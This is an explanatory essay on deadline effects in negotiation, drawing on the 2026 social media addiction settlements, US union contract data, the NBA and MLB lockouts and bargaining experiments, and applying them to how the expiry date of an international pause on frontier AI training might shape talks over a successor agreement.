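# Deadline effects in bargaining and expiry dates on AI moratoria

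## What is a deadline effect, and what would it mean for an AI pause to expire?

Negotiators often reach agreement only when their time has almost run out, as happened in a Los Angeles lawsuit in the autumn of 2026. Two teenagers, called S.J. and K.D.B. in the court documents, had sued the companies behind Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that the apps were addictive by design and had harmed their mental health. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta, which owns Instagram, settled with S.J. a few days before the trial and with K.D.B. on Friday 30 October, two days after jury selection began, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap, which owns Snapchat, was the last company to settle, doing so the following Monday while jury selection was still under way, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches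 settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026).

The deadline effect is the concentration of agreements at or just before a time limit. Simsek and Yildiz (2014), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, count it among the most robust empirical patterns in bargaining. It matters for AI policy because some researchers want governments to adopt a moratorium, or pause, on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). Development would be temporarily halted or capped while governments agreed on lasting rules. If the pause ends on a fixed date, that date is also the deadline for negotiating whatever comes next.

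Deadlines matter because of what each party expects to get if the deadline passes without agreement, which is called its disagreement payoff. For Snap this was the trial, with its legal fees, bad publicity and risk of damages. In March a jury in the first of these cases had found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, a small sum for companies of that size. The thousands of similar suits still pending probably mattered more. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) explains that the teenagers' claims served as test cases, and that early verdicts help lawyers judge what the remaining cases are worth.

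Suppose the teenagers expected to gain a sum P from the trial after costs, and Snap expected the trial to cost it a larger sum D, including its fees and the effect on other suits. Any settlement between P and D would then leave both sides better off than a trial. Such a range often exists because trials are expensive for everyone, but it may not exist if each side is confident of winning.

### Deadlines from outside and deadlines the parties set

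In Los Angeles the court controlled the calendar, so the parties needed its approval for a postponement. Negotiating parties set many other deadlines themselves and can move them.

The American basketball league, the NBA, had a dispute of that sort in 1998. *Famous Negotiations Cases*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, recounts how team owners and players reached a stalemate over a new labour contract in March. The owners declared a lockout when there was no deal by midnight on 30 June, and both sides lost hundreds of millions of dollars over the next six months of talks. The owners then set their own deadline by announcing that they would cancel the rest of the season if there was no agreement by 7 January 1999, and the dispute ended under that deadline.

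The owners could have let 7 January slip, and carrying out their threat would have cost them a season's revenue too. A self-imposed deadline therefore works only to the extent that the other side believes it. A deadline can also pass with little change. Economists call a dispute a holdout when employees keep working on the old terms after their labour contract expires and talks continue. In a holdout, neither side has to take the disagreement payoff on the day the contract expires.

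The end date of an AI pause may look firm to one party and flexible to another. For a company under the pause, the date is set by others, much as a trial date is for a defendant, although the company, unlike the defendant, can lobby over it. The governments that wrote the date into a treaty can change it together, but a single government usually cannot change it without breaking the agreement or withdrawing from it.

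### What a pause would restrict, and what a lapse would bring back

Most detailed proposals focus on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips made in a handful of factories, so inspectors have something physical to count.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a cap on the computation used to train AI models. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much to train. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring,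 and smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

Models can keep improving under a compute cap of this sort, because better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that this number falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If the factor is g, a run at a cap of C after t years is worth as much as a run of C × g^t on the first day. With a cap of 10^24 operations and a two-year pause, a permitted run at the end would match one of 9 × 10^24 at the start under the low estimate, and one of 3.6 × 10^27 under the high estimate. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research. How well that would work is uncertain,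 since research is much harder for inspectors to monitor than chips.

If the pause lapses, meaning that it reaches its expiry date and nothing replaces it, developers regain the right to train at any scale. The restrictions on research also end, and the legal basis for inspecting data centres ends unless another agreement preserves it.

But conditions would have changed by the time a pause lapsed. Algorithms would have improved at least a little. The stock of chips would probably have grown, since the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose tracks new chips but does not ban making them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end, Finke (2026) points out that AI developers who feel sure the agreement will not be renewed can spend the time before expiry preparing for increased development. The first training runs after a lapse could then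 be a bigger jump than any the companies would have made in ordinary competition. A pause could conceivably delay dangerous systems by a few years but make their arrival more abrupt.

### The three outcomes at the end date

A pause with an end date can lead to a successor agreement, an extension or a lapse. A successor agreement is the set of lasting rules that the pause was supposed to give governments time to negotiate. An extension keeps the pause in force past its original end date.

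Treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons have been replaced, extended and left to expire, as Finke's survey of earlier agreements shows. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991 for fifteen years, with an option to extend it for five more. Later treaties replaced it, and the last of these was New START in 2010. The two governments extended New START for five years shortly before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

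These outcomes overlap. Finke imagines governments relaxing a compute cap in steps, and observes that raising it far enough amounts to ending the agreement. A successor agreement with a cap so high that no developer will reach it for years is close to a lapse. An extension may give negotiators time they need, or it may let them avoid deciding anything. If everyone expects an extension, the end date stops working as a deadline, because nobody expects to face the disagreement payoff on that date.

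A sunset clause ends a law or agreement on a set date unless it is renewed, so the restriction lapses by default. When the date comes, its supporters have to assemble agreement again, and any party whose consent is necessary can end the restriction by doing nothing. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, had the opposite default. After a minimum term of about fourteen years, it stayed in force until one of the signatories gave two years' notice. Under this kind of automatic renewal, a party that wants to leave has to act publicly.

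Scher and colleagues propose an AI pause that would last until certain safety conditions hold, while Finke recommends a fixed term with a possible extension.

### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that a fixed expiry date will push governments to reach a deal. While talks can always continue next month, a negotiator who makes a painful concession today may be giving up something that waiting would have saved. A firm date removes the option of waiting. If every government regards a lapse as worse than the successor agreement on offer, each must choose, at the same time as its rivals, between a deal it can tolerate and a return to the race it joined the pause to escape. The date may also make the pause possible in the first place. Finke expects governments to prefer agreements that leave them a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. A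 state that would never sign an indefinite ban might sign one for a few years, and would then be part of the talks.

The other expectation is that a fixed date lets each side work out how long it has to wait. A company or government that hopes to do well once the restrictions end does not need to concede anything. It can wait out the pause by complying fully, stalling in the talks, and regaining its freedom on the expiry date.

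A little algebra shows why the date matters here. Let L be what a party expects from a lapse, S what it expects from the successor agreement on offer, c the yearly cost to it of living under the pause, and n the number of years left. If signing the successor would end the pause at once, waiting is the better choice when

L − c × n > S.

A party that prefers a lapse to the successor (L greater than S) loses less by waiting as each year passes, because n, the number of years left in the pause, is shrinking. Under a pause with no end date, n has no known limit, so the losses from waiting could grow indefinitely, and a party that wants the restrictions lifted has to bargain for it.

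The effect of a deadline therefore depends largely on the disagreement payoffs, which are what each party gets if there is no deal. In Los Angeles, failing to agree meant a trial, which would have cost both sides money. When an AI pause expires, a restriction is lifted, and some of the parties under it may want that. If every party whose consent is needed fears a lapse, the expiry date puts pressure on all of them to agree. A single one that welcomes a lapse may block agreement, unless the others can offer it something better. Parties can also misjudge their prospects, and a government that wrongly expects to win a renewed race will hold out as stubbornly as one that is right.

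### Late agreement and likely agreement

Negotiators strike many deals at the last minute, but these deals alone do not support the first expectation, because when people agree is a separate matter from whether they agree.

In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 80 would settle without a deadline, at times scattered over two years. If every dispute had the same trial date, perhaps 60 of the 80 settlements would come in the final week, since neither side would see a reason to make its best offer sooner. The total would still be 80. It might even fall to 70 if some pairs waited too long and ran out of time, and the final week would look nearly as crowded. Settlements can therefore cluster before a deadline whether the deadline helps, does harm or has no effect.

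Snap's settlement is ambiguous in the same way. By November the other three companies had settled with both teenagers, and a jury had already shown what it might award. Snap had also settled the first of these cases, a week before jury selection in January. It may well have intended to settle all along, in which case the trial date explains little beyond the timing. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026) reported that TikTok reached an agreement in principle hours before jury selection in January, while the claims against Meta and YouTube went ahead. Looking only at last-minute settlements leaves out the defendants who did not settle by the deadline.

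Deadlines that the parties set themselves are even harder to interpret. Negotiators may announce a final date because they can already see a deal coming, in which case the expected deal caused the deadline. The NBA owners issued their ultimatum after six months of mounting losses on both sides, and those losses might have forced a settlement in January anyway.

Better evidence comes from comparing negotiations under more and less time pressure and counting the failures as well as the deals. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled earlier research that allowed this comparison. It found that high time pressure made concessions and agreement more likely, which gives the first expectation some support. But two of its other findings suggest that the effect could be weaker for an AI pause. Time pressure changed negotiators' strategies less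 in complex negotiations than in simple ones, and its effects were weaker against an inflexible opponent. Talks between the United States and China over who may train which AI models would be extremely complex, and a party that is waiting out the pause has a strong reason to be inflexible.

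## How often do lawsuits and labour contracts settle at the last moment?

Lawsuits and labour contracts leave dated records, so researchers can compare the date of an agreement with the deadline. Economists who write about deadlines often cite two sets of American figures, one for civil cases in Arizona and the other for some 5,000 union contracts. Both show a burst of agreements close to the deadline. But most of the union negotiations ran past it, a finding that people cite much less often.

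### The last month before a trial

Williams reported in 1983 on a set of civil cases in Arizona, of which 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent settled on the day of the trial. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites these figures to introduce a set of laboratory experiments, and *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) also cites them.

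If the 70 percent that settled during the month include the 13 percent that settled on the day of the trial, the other 57 percent settled at a rate of about two percent a day. In that case, the day of the trial had six or seven times as many settlements as an average day in the rest of the month.

It is less clear what the 70 percent is a percentage of. Vasserman and Yildiz put the share of American cases that go to trial at about 5 percent, and lawyers often wrongly conclude that the other 95 percent settle. Judges dismiss some of those cases, and plaintiffs drop others. In 4,000 case records from Hawaii's courts, from 1996 and 2007, Barkai and Kent found that 88 percent of tort cases (mostly injury claims) settled, but only around half of most other civil cases did. If Arizona's courts were similar, 70 percent of all civil cases could hardly have settled in the final month. Williams's figure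 makes more sense as a share of settlements, or of the cases still open as trial approached.

Later court studies are mixed. Two from 1996 estimated how an open case's chance of settling changes over time. Fournier and Zuehlke found that the chance rises more and more steeply, while Kessler found that it falls slightly. Vasserman and Yildiz, who review both, note that many cases settle at the deadline in studies that track the trial date. One case may come to trial after a year and another after three, so comparing cases by age makes a rush to settle just before trial harder to see.

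So the courtroom evidence for a deadline effect is real, but the best-known numbers are old and come from a single state.

### What happened to 5,002 union contracts

The labour data are much richer. In *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, Cramton and Tracy (1992) examined 5,002 American contract negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. For each day before and after the old contract expired, they calculated what share of the negotiations still open that morning settled that day.

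Only 12 percent of negotiations settled before the expiry date. Of those still open, 15 percent settled on the date itself, and 24 percent of the remainder settled the day after. Out of every 100 negotiations, that is about 13 on the expiry date and 18 the day after, or about 31 in total. It seems fair to count the extra day, since negotiators who bargain through the night past a midnight deadline sign on the following date.

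| Outcome | Share of negotiations |
|---|---|
| Settled before the contract expired | 12% |
| Settled on the expiry date | about 13% |
| Settled the next day | about 18% |
| Holdout | 47% |
| Strike | 10% |
| Lockout | 0.4% |

The settlement rate fell sharply after the first day past expiry, to around 4 percent a day and then, within a week, to about 2 percent. From then on, roughly 11 percent of the open disputes settled each week, so it took more than two weeks to settle as large a share of them as had settled on that first day.

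The union contract data are better evidence than the Arizona figures, because a trial usually ends the bargaining and leaves little to compare with the rush of settlements just before it. Union negotiators keep talking after a contract expires, and the sudden drop in their settlement rate suggests that the expiry date itself, not just the passage of time, had been leading them to settle.

Even so, 57 percent of the negotiations had not reached agreement by the day after the contract expired, and Cramton and Tracy class all of these as disputes. The proportion ranged from 43 percent in utilities to 73 percent in transportation. Only 18 percent of the disputes were strikes. Nearly all the others were holdouts, in which employees kept working after the contract expired.

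"Dispute" may be too strong a word for some of these holdouts. *Determinants of US labor disputes*, a later paper by the same two economists, dates a holdout from the contract's expiry because they cannot observe when cooperation breaks down. A negotiation would therefore count as a holdout even if the union and employer were on good terms and just needed another week to finish the details. But half of the holdouts lasted longer than 32 days, and the average was 63 days, so many probably involved more than unfinished details.

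### How a holdout takes the force out of a deadline

American labour law makes it easy for the two sides to hold out, or keep bargaining after a contract expires. Under the National Labor Relations Act, the old contract's terms continue to apply, and the employer cannot change them on its own until the talks reach an impasse. The union can still strike and the employer can still lock the workers out, but if neither does, work continues much as it did before the contract expired.

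Some costs do build up after a contract expires. Cramton and Tracy mention that workers may do only what the old contract strictly requires, that more efficient working practices have to wait, and that customers may be wary of a firm that could soon face a strike. But these costs grow gradually and don't force the parties to act on a particular night. If there has been no strike, employers also sometimes backdate the new wage to the day the old contract expired, which means the workers lose little by settling late.

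A holdout is not a failure in the way that a strike is, because these negotiations still ended in a new contract without a stoppage, though after the deadline. The 47 percent figure is a poor result if a deadline is meant to produce an agreement on time, but it looks much better if the aim is to reach one without a stoppage.

When a labour contract expires, the law by default keeps its terms in force while the parties negotiate, whereas a sunset clause in an AI pause would end the limits on the expiry date. Governments could agree to keep observing the limits during talks, but each would have to trust the others, and their companies, not to start training. Expecting such an arrangement would weaken the deadline, just as expecting an extension would, but missing the date would also do less harm.

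### Why some unions strike instead

A union whose contract has expired can strike or keep working, and its choice depends a good deal on what its members would give up by striking. If prices have risen faster than pay, workers lose less buying power by walking out. If unemployment is low, strikers can more easily find temporary work. Cramton and Tracy report that strikes become more common after real wages fall and when unemployment declines. *Logit Estimates of Strike Incidence from Canadian Contract Data* (Gunderson, Kervin and Reid, 1986), one of the studies they cite, found the link with real wages in Canada.

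The share of negotiations that ran past the deadline varied much less from year to year than the share that led to strikes. Economic conditions seem to have affected what negotiators did after missing the deadline more than whether they missed it.

The cost of a strike to the employer also matters. Canadian provinces write most of their own labour laws, so researchers can compare strike rates under different rules. Some provinces have banned employers from hiring replacements for strikers, which supporters argued would reduce strikes. Gunderson, Kervin and Reid (1989), in *The Effect of Labour Relations Legislation on Strike Incidence*, studied 3,347 agreements and found significantly more strikes under such bans. Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy (1999), in *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages*, estimated the increase at 12 percentage points, although the estimate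 narrowly missed even a lenient test of statistical significance. A ban makes a strike more expensive for the employer, so the union, which decides whether to call one, gains more leverage by striking.

Making a lapse painful can help secure a successor agreement only if the pain falls on the party that might otherwise let the pause lapse. If it falls mainly on the others, that party gains leverage.

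Canadian law also offers a rough test of what happens when the authorities move a deadline. If official conciliation (talks with a government mediator) fails, many provinces require a cooling-off period before the union can strike, which gives the parties more time and a new deadline. A 1989 study by Gunderson and colleagues found no significant link between the length of this period and the likelihood of a strike. Cramton and colleagues studied private-sector contracts from 1967 to 1993 and found a small reduction in strikes that could easily be chance. They estimate that two rounds of conciliation followed by a two-week cooling-off period would cut the strike rate by 4.8 percentage points, from an average of 16 percent, but the estimate is imprecise and most of the reduction comes from the conciliation. Overall, the extra deadline did little to bring about agreements.

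### Baseball's contract runs out

One side may refuse a holdout, as the owners of America's Major League Baseball teams did when their five-year agreement with the players expired at 11:59 p.m. on 1 December 2026. The two sides had been talking since May. Their 25th session broke up about eight and a half hours before the deadline, with the owners still demanding a salary cap and the players still rejecting it (Brandt and Blum, *MLB officially locks out players; labor fight risks 2027 season*, 2026). There was no last-minute rush to agree, and the owners locked the players out at 12:01 a.m. with no further meetings planned, as the league's own report, *Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences lockout* (2026), confirms.

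The owners could have let the old terms continue. Rob Manfred, the league's commissioner, told fans that the lockout was meant to avoid a repeat of 1994, when the teams played on without a new agreement. That holdout lasted until August, when the players began a strike that wiped out the rest of the season, including the World Series. Because they had worked past the expiry date, the players could choose when to stop, and they stopped before the championship games. A lockout in December takes that choice away. Manfred also described it as "designed to motivate the parties to move towards each other", which amounts to restoring the pressure that a holdout would have removed.

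A lockout in December may not restore much pressure yet, because there are no games to play and it costs both sides little. Brandt and Blum report that nobody expects serious movement on money before mid-February, when spring training is supposed to start. The season is due to open on 24 March. The previous lockout ended on its 99th day, in March 2022, when team representatives outvoted a committee of senior players who had unanimously opposed the deal. Some in management concluded that the players would split if a stoppage went on long enough, and owners who believe this have a reason to wait.

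The December date mattered more to individual players, who risked months without a contract, than to the league and the union, which faced only a winter without signings. Teams and players expected the lockout to freeze signings, so they hurried to complete contracts before it began. By the evening before the deadline, teams had committed more than $2.1 billion to over 60 of the 183 players who were free to change clubs.

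The expiry of an AI pause could be a similarly soft deadline. If no company could start a very large training run until some months after the pause lapsed, negotiators might treat the start of that run as the real deadline. The two dates would coincide if companies had their data centres ready in advance.

### The missing comparison

None of these figures shows how many of the disputes would have settled without a deadline, because every lawsuit in the Arizona sample was heading for a trial and every union contract had an expiry date.

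The samples also omit some of the most informative negotiations. Cramton and Tracy excluded contracts that were renegotiated and took effect before the old ones expired, so the true share of early agreements was higher than 12 percent. They also excluded railways and airlines, which are covered by a different law. In those industries, a holdout typically continues until official mediation is complete, after which Congress often settles major disputes itself. The Canadian records used by Cramton and colleagues consist of settlements, so they would omit any negotiation that never produced a contract. Unions and employers nearly always have to reach a deal eventually if the business is to keep running with the same workforce. Governments negotiating over AI have no such need, so a treaty that misses its deadline may never be agreed.

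In the courts, it is hard to separate the effect of the trial date from the effects of everything else that happens as it approaches. Lawyers have to finish taking testimony, exchange evidence and prepare exhibits by deadlines counted back from the trial. Meanwhile, they learn more about the strength of each side's case, and their fees mount. Any of this could prompt a settlement in the last month. The lawyers Barkai and Kent surveyed most often named telephone conversations as the main event leading to a settlement, in 26 percent of cases, and lawyers presumably telephone each other more when a trial is near.

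The closest thing to a comparison between cases with and without an imminent trial came in 2020, when the U.S. federal courts suspended jury trials because of COVID-19. *COVID-19 and the U.S. District Courts* (Germano, Lau and Garri, 2022) found that civil jury trials fell by 80 percent in the first year of the pandemic. If most people settle because a trial is imminent, unsettled cases should have piled up. But the courts closed only 6 percent fewer civil cases over the first two years than over the two years before, and the number of new cases also fell by 6 percent. By the second year, the typical civil case was taking 7 percent longer.

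Such a small change suggests that many cases would end at about the same time even without a jury trial approaching, but it is far from proof. The count of closed cases includes dismissals and judges' rulings as well as settlements, and judges kept working by video. The courts also tended to suspend trials for only a few weeks at a time, so most litigants still had a trial deadline but could not rely on the date.

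## What do bargaining experiments show about deadlines?

In a laboratory, researchers can give some pairs of bargainers a deadline and others none, or vary its length, and count how many pairs fail to agree. Court and union records don't allow that comparison. Bargainers in the laboratory also rush to agree at the end. But in two experiments that varied the time limit and paid people real money, more pairs ended up with nothing when the deadline was tight.

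### Dividing lottery tickets

The economist Alvin Roth and several colleagues studied a simple kind of bargaining. Two people had a set time to divide lottery tickets in any way they both accepted, and if they failed they got nothing. A player who bargained for 70 percent of the tickets had a 70 percent chance of winning a personal cash prize. As Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, using tickets let the experimenters ignore differences in how people feel about risk. Each player would either win the prize or not, so cautious players and gamblers alike wanted as many tickets as possible.

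In a version that Roth and Murnighan published in 1982, one player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. Each player knew their own prize. The experimenters varied whether players also knew the other's prize, and whether they could tell how much the other player knew.

The terms of the deals depended heavily on this information. If the $5 players did not know about the $20 prize, agreements clustered around an even split of the tickets. If they did know, many pairs settled near 20 percent for the $20 player and 80 percent for the $5 player, which gives each an expected $4. The failure rate was highest, at 33 percent, when the $5 players knew both prizes and the $20 players knew only their own, but the $5 players did not know that the $20 players lacked this information. A $5 player then could not tell whether an opponent's disbelief was honest or a bargaining ploy.

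In 1988, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker studied the timing of agreements and found large concentrations very close to the deadline. Gneezy and colleagues, including Roth, describe this clustering as far more robust to changes in the bargaining conditions than other aspects of the outcome. How late a deal is reached is therefore a poor guide to its terms or to how close the parties came to failing.

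### A game in which the deadline decides who has the upper hand

Gneezy and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether bargainers delay on purpose. They adapted the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of money and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In their "reverse" version, the proposer can make a higher offer after each refusal.

The players had 25 tokens to divide, worth five cents each. Every new offer had to be at least one token higher than the last and leave both players with something. If both players care only about money, the proposer would rather offer one more token after a refusal than get nothing. The responder can therefore keep refusing until the offer reaches 24, which leaves the proposer with one token.

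A deadline reverses this. The proposer can wait until the last second to make an offer, leaving no time for another. A responder who cares only about money should then accept even one token.

The experimenters had 96 people, mostly students from the Boston area, play 25 rounds each with changing partners. Some had no time limit, some had three minutes and some had one minute. The splits were far from the theoretical extremes, partly because proposers walked away from responders who seemed greedy. Without a deadline, proposers ended the game after 4 of 166 refusals of a 12-token offer, but after 25 of 128 refusals of a 13-token offer. Still, responders received less under shorter deadlines, as predicted. They averaged 13.3 tokens per agreement without a deadline, 11.5 with three minutes and 10.5 with one minute.

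Proposers gained this advantage by stalling. With a one-minute limit, 87.5 percent of agreements came in the last ten seconds, and with a three-minute limit, about three quarters came in the last 20 seconds. Pairs hardly needed that long, since 42 percent of agreements without a deadline came within 40 seconds. The three-minute deadline made people settle later, on average, than they did with no deadline.

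Gneezy and colleagues focus on how the players split the tokens, but readers can also use their counts of agreements to calculate how often bargaining failed and what each side earned, counting failures as zero.

| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games played | 300 | 450 | 450 |
| Games without agreement | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| Games without agreement, last five rounds | 2% | 12% | 22% |
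| Proposer's average earnings per game | 10.2 tokens | 10.8 tokens | 11.3 tokens |
| Responder's average earnings per game | 11.7 tokens | 9.2 tokens | 8.2 tokens |

Players without a deadline had almost stopped failing by the end of the session. Those with a one-minute deadline failed as often in the last five rounds as they had overall, so inexperience alone doesn't explain their failures.

The one-minute deadline raised proposers' earnings by about one token per game and lowered responders' by about three and a half. A party that benefits from the last move may therefore want a tight deadline even though it reduces the two sides' combined earnings. A negotiator who calls for a firm end date may expect to be in the stronger position on that date.

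That advantage came from the rules of the game. In an ordinary ultimatum game, the proposer makes the final offer with or without a deadline. In *Deadline Effects in Ultimatum Bargaining* (2001), Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky tested a version in which the proposer could repeat a demand over several periods. Gneezy and colleagues report that this option made little difference to the split as long as the sum at stake stayed the same.

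The same three researchers later varied the rules more widely. *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining* (Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky, 2005) compares constant sums with sums that shrank over time, and fixed roles with alternating ones. People agreed earlier when the sum shrank and when they alternated roles, so both changes weakened the deadline effect, but only alternating roles significantly reduced the number of failures. A shrinking sum made delay costly but did not clearly produce more agreements, which is a reason not to assume that a costly pause would make a successor agreement more likely.

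### Ten minutes or ninety seconds

An experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey tested more directly whether a shorter deadline helps. In 2014 and 2015, 360 students played in pairs as the heads of two departments who had to divide a salary budget. They first took a general knowledge quiz. The experimenters then told each pair who had done better, and that the company had previously paid the better performer 14,000 points and the other 7,000. A die roll set the new budget at either 15,000 or 27,000 points, and the two had to agree on how to divide it.

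The design gave each side a reasonable argument. The better quiz performers could point to precedent and ask for two thirds of the budget, while their partners could argue that the quiz had no effect on the budget's size and ask for half. Each pair bargained once, exchanging offers and messages by computer, and earned nothing from the bargaining if time ran out.

Of the 89 pairs given ten minutes, 4 (4.5 percent) failed to agree, compared with 22 (31.4 percent) of the 70 pairs given ninety seconds. In a smaller group given 45 seconds, the failure rate was 38 percent.

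The students with ninety seconds still had time to bargain, making an average of 5.2 proposals per pair, compared with 11.5 in the ten-minute group. The two groups' opening positions were about equally far apart, and players in the pairs that agreed conceded about as much in both groups. The short deadline does not seem to have made the students more accommodating, and it left them less time to close the gap. There is some evidence that it most harmed pairs whose first proposals were furthest apart.

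Among pairs that reached agreement, half of those in the ninety-second group did so in the last five seconds, compared with 31 percent in the ten-minute group. This suggests a stronger deadline effect under time pressure, but the comparison changes when pairs that failed to agree are included.

| Outcome, as a share of all pairs | Ten minutes | Ninety seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before the last five seconds | 66% | 34% |
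| Agreed in the last five seconds | 29% | 34% |
| No agreement | 4.5% | 31% |

The share of pairs that made a last-moment deal rose only from 29 to 34 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of early deals fell by about half, while failures rose sevenfold. Last-moment deals made up more of the agreements mainly because there were fewer other agreements. The deadline would have seemed to work well to anyone who looked only at the signed deals.

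Shortening the deadline hardly changed the terms of the deals. The better performers received an average of 59 percent of the budget when they had ten minutes to bargain and 60 percent when they had ninety seconds. Equal splits became less common, which may mean that people under time pressure rely more on precedent, although exact two-thirds splits did not become reliably more common.

This experiment compares a short deadline with a longer one, so it cannot show how the students would have done without a deadline. They also played only once and may have misjudged how quickly ninety seconds would pass. Practice sometimes helps. Sutter and colleagues found in 2003 that responders in an ordinary ultimatum game rejected about 60 percent of offers under time pressure and 20 percent without it, but the difference disappeared when people played repeatedly. But the one-minute players in Boston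 were still failing in more than a fifth of their games after twenty rounds of practice.

### Why other research is kinder to deadlines

These results seem to conflict with the review by Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, which found that high time pressure made agreement more likely. The kind of bargaining may explain part of the difference. Much of the research on time pressure comes from psychology and management, where experimenters often did not tie meaningful payments to the outcome. Some also let people trade across several issues, so that both sides could gain. In the Boston and Bilkent experiments, one player's gain was always the other's loss. Findings vary even within psychology, where studies by Carnevale and Lawler in 1986 and by Mosterd and Rutte in 2000 found fewer agreements under time pressure.

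Don Moore, a psychologist who studies negotiation, made a more favourable case for deadlines in 2004. He found that negotiators expect a final deadline to weaken their position and often prefer to keep it secret. This is usually a mistake, because one side's deadline ends the bargaining for both. The other side has a reason to concede sooner if it knows about the deadline, but otherwise it may keep bargaining slowly until time runs out.

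These findings conflict less than they seem to. Moore mainly asked whether a deadline harms the negotiator who has it, and whether that negotiator should reveal it. At Bilkent the deadline was common knowledge from the start, so secrecy could not have caused the failures. A deadline can cause more negotiations to collapse without putting either side at a disadvantage in the deals they do make. The end date of an AI pause would be public, so governments would already have the benefit of disclosure that Moore identified, but they could still run out of time.

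More time can also hinder agreement. Alberti and colleagues found in 2017 that longer horizons led to more disagreements because people conceded less. Harinck and De Dreu reported in 2004 that negotiators could get stuck in an early impasse more often under low time pressure than under high. A deadline might therefore be too soon for the parties to close the gap between them, or so distant that they see no reason to start conceding. These experiments cannot be used to work out how many months would be too few or too many for a treaty.

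People may tend to set deadlines too short. *Ultimatum Deadlines* reports an experiment on a related problem, in which one person makes an offer and chooses when it expires. Proposers tended to choose deadlines that were too short, while the shortest deadline responders would accept was, on average, about right. The paper's model suggests that proposers who are unsure about the other side's situation should usually allow more time, unless they are extremely unsure. Governments drafting an AI pause would know little about each other's private plans, which is a reason to be wary of a very early end date.

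### From students to states

In most of these experiments, both players got nothing if they missed the deadline. A deadline should work best under these conditions, because neither side has a reason to want the talks to fail. Even so, nearly a third of the pairs given ninety seconds failed to agree. Agreement would presumably be harder in an AI negotiation if one government welcomed the moratorium's expiry.

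The players also could not extend the deadline. A pair that was one token apart when time ran out earned the same as a pair that had never come close. Governments that close to a deal would probably give themselves another month, much as most unions and employers keep talking after a contract expires. The experiments may therefore overstate both how often treaty talks would fail and how strongly a treaty's end date would push governments to agree.

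The bargainers also had no mediators, allies or voters. The closest they came to having a third party was in another version of the Boston game, where a proposer who gave up on one responder could start again with a second. With a three-minute deadline, only one of 225 games ended without agreement, and responders accepted an average of just 8.5 tokens. Competition for the deal seems to have nearly eliminated failure and reduced what responders received. The United States could not replace China with another partner, since an agreement that excluded either country would leave a leading AI developer unrestricted. Outsiders might help by proposing compromises, or make a deal harder by demanding concessions of their own.

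A student could not strengthen their position by stalling, which is the most important difference from waiting out an AI pause. A player who did nothing for eighty seconds had the same quiz result and the same claim on the money as before. During an AI pause, better algorithms and more chips could make a lapse more attractive in the second year than in the first. Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky tested the opposite case, using shrinking sums so that delay made both players poorer. An experiment closer to an AI pause would increase one player's payoff from failing to agree as time passed.

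## Why do negotiators wait for the deadline?

The proposers who stalled in the Boston experiment had a good reason, since the rules favoured whoever made the last offer. Most negotiators have no such rule to exploit, and simple economic theory suggests they should not wait at all. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) sets out the standard argument for talks in which one side makes all the offers. On the last day, the respondent will accept anything better than nothing, so the proposer asks for the best possible terms and gets them. A day earlier, the respondent knows that refusing will only bring the same offer the next day, and so accepts. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the first offer should succeed.

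Economists explain late deals by dropping some of the assumptions behind this argument. The 2025 paper drops the assumption of perfect memory. Its respondent loses track of time, does not notice that the deadline is close, and may reject even the final offer. That could happen in a large organisation, but governments negotiating over a treaty presumably know when it expires. Most other explanations assume that one side knows something the other does not, or that the two sides see something differently.

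### A seller who has to guess

The economists William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz published a model in 2013 that produces both early deals and a rush at the end. A seller owns a good that is worth nothing to the seller and v to the buyer, and only the buyer knows v. The seller names a price, and if the buyer refuses it, the seller can keep naming new ones until time T. Both prefer a deal today to the same deal later. If they have not agreed by T, the seller gets αv and the buyer gets βv, which are their disagreement payoffs. The remaining share of the good's value, 1 − α − β, is lost.

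In talks over an AI pause, the sale would represent signing the successor agreement, T the expiry date, and the shares α and β what the two sides expect if the pause lapses.

The seller would like to announce a high price and never lower it. But a refusal suggests that the buyer values the good less than the seller had hoped, which tempts the seller to cut the price, and the buyer knows this. A buyer who values the good highly loses the most by waiting for a cut, so such a buyer accepts early and pays more. A buyer who values it less holds out. The price falls gradually, and each small cut persuades only a narrow range of possible buyers to accept, because the rest expect another cut.

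If the seller can change the price at any moment, they can expect to earn exactly as much by waiting until the deadline and making a single offer as by making earlier offers too. Any benefit from the early sales goes to the buyers.

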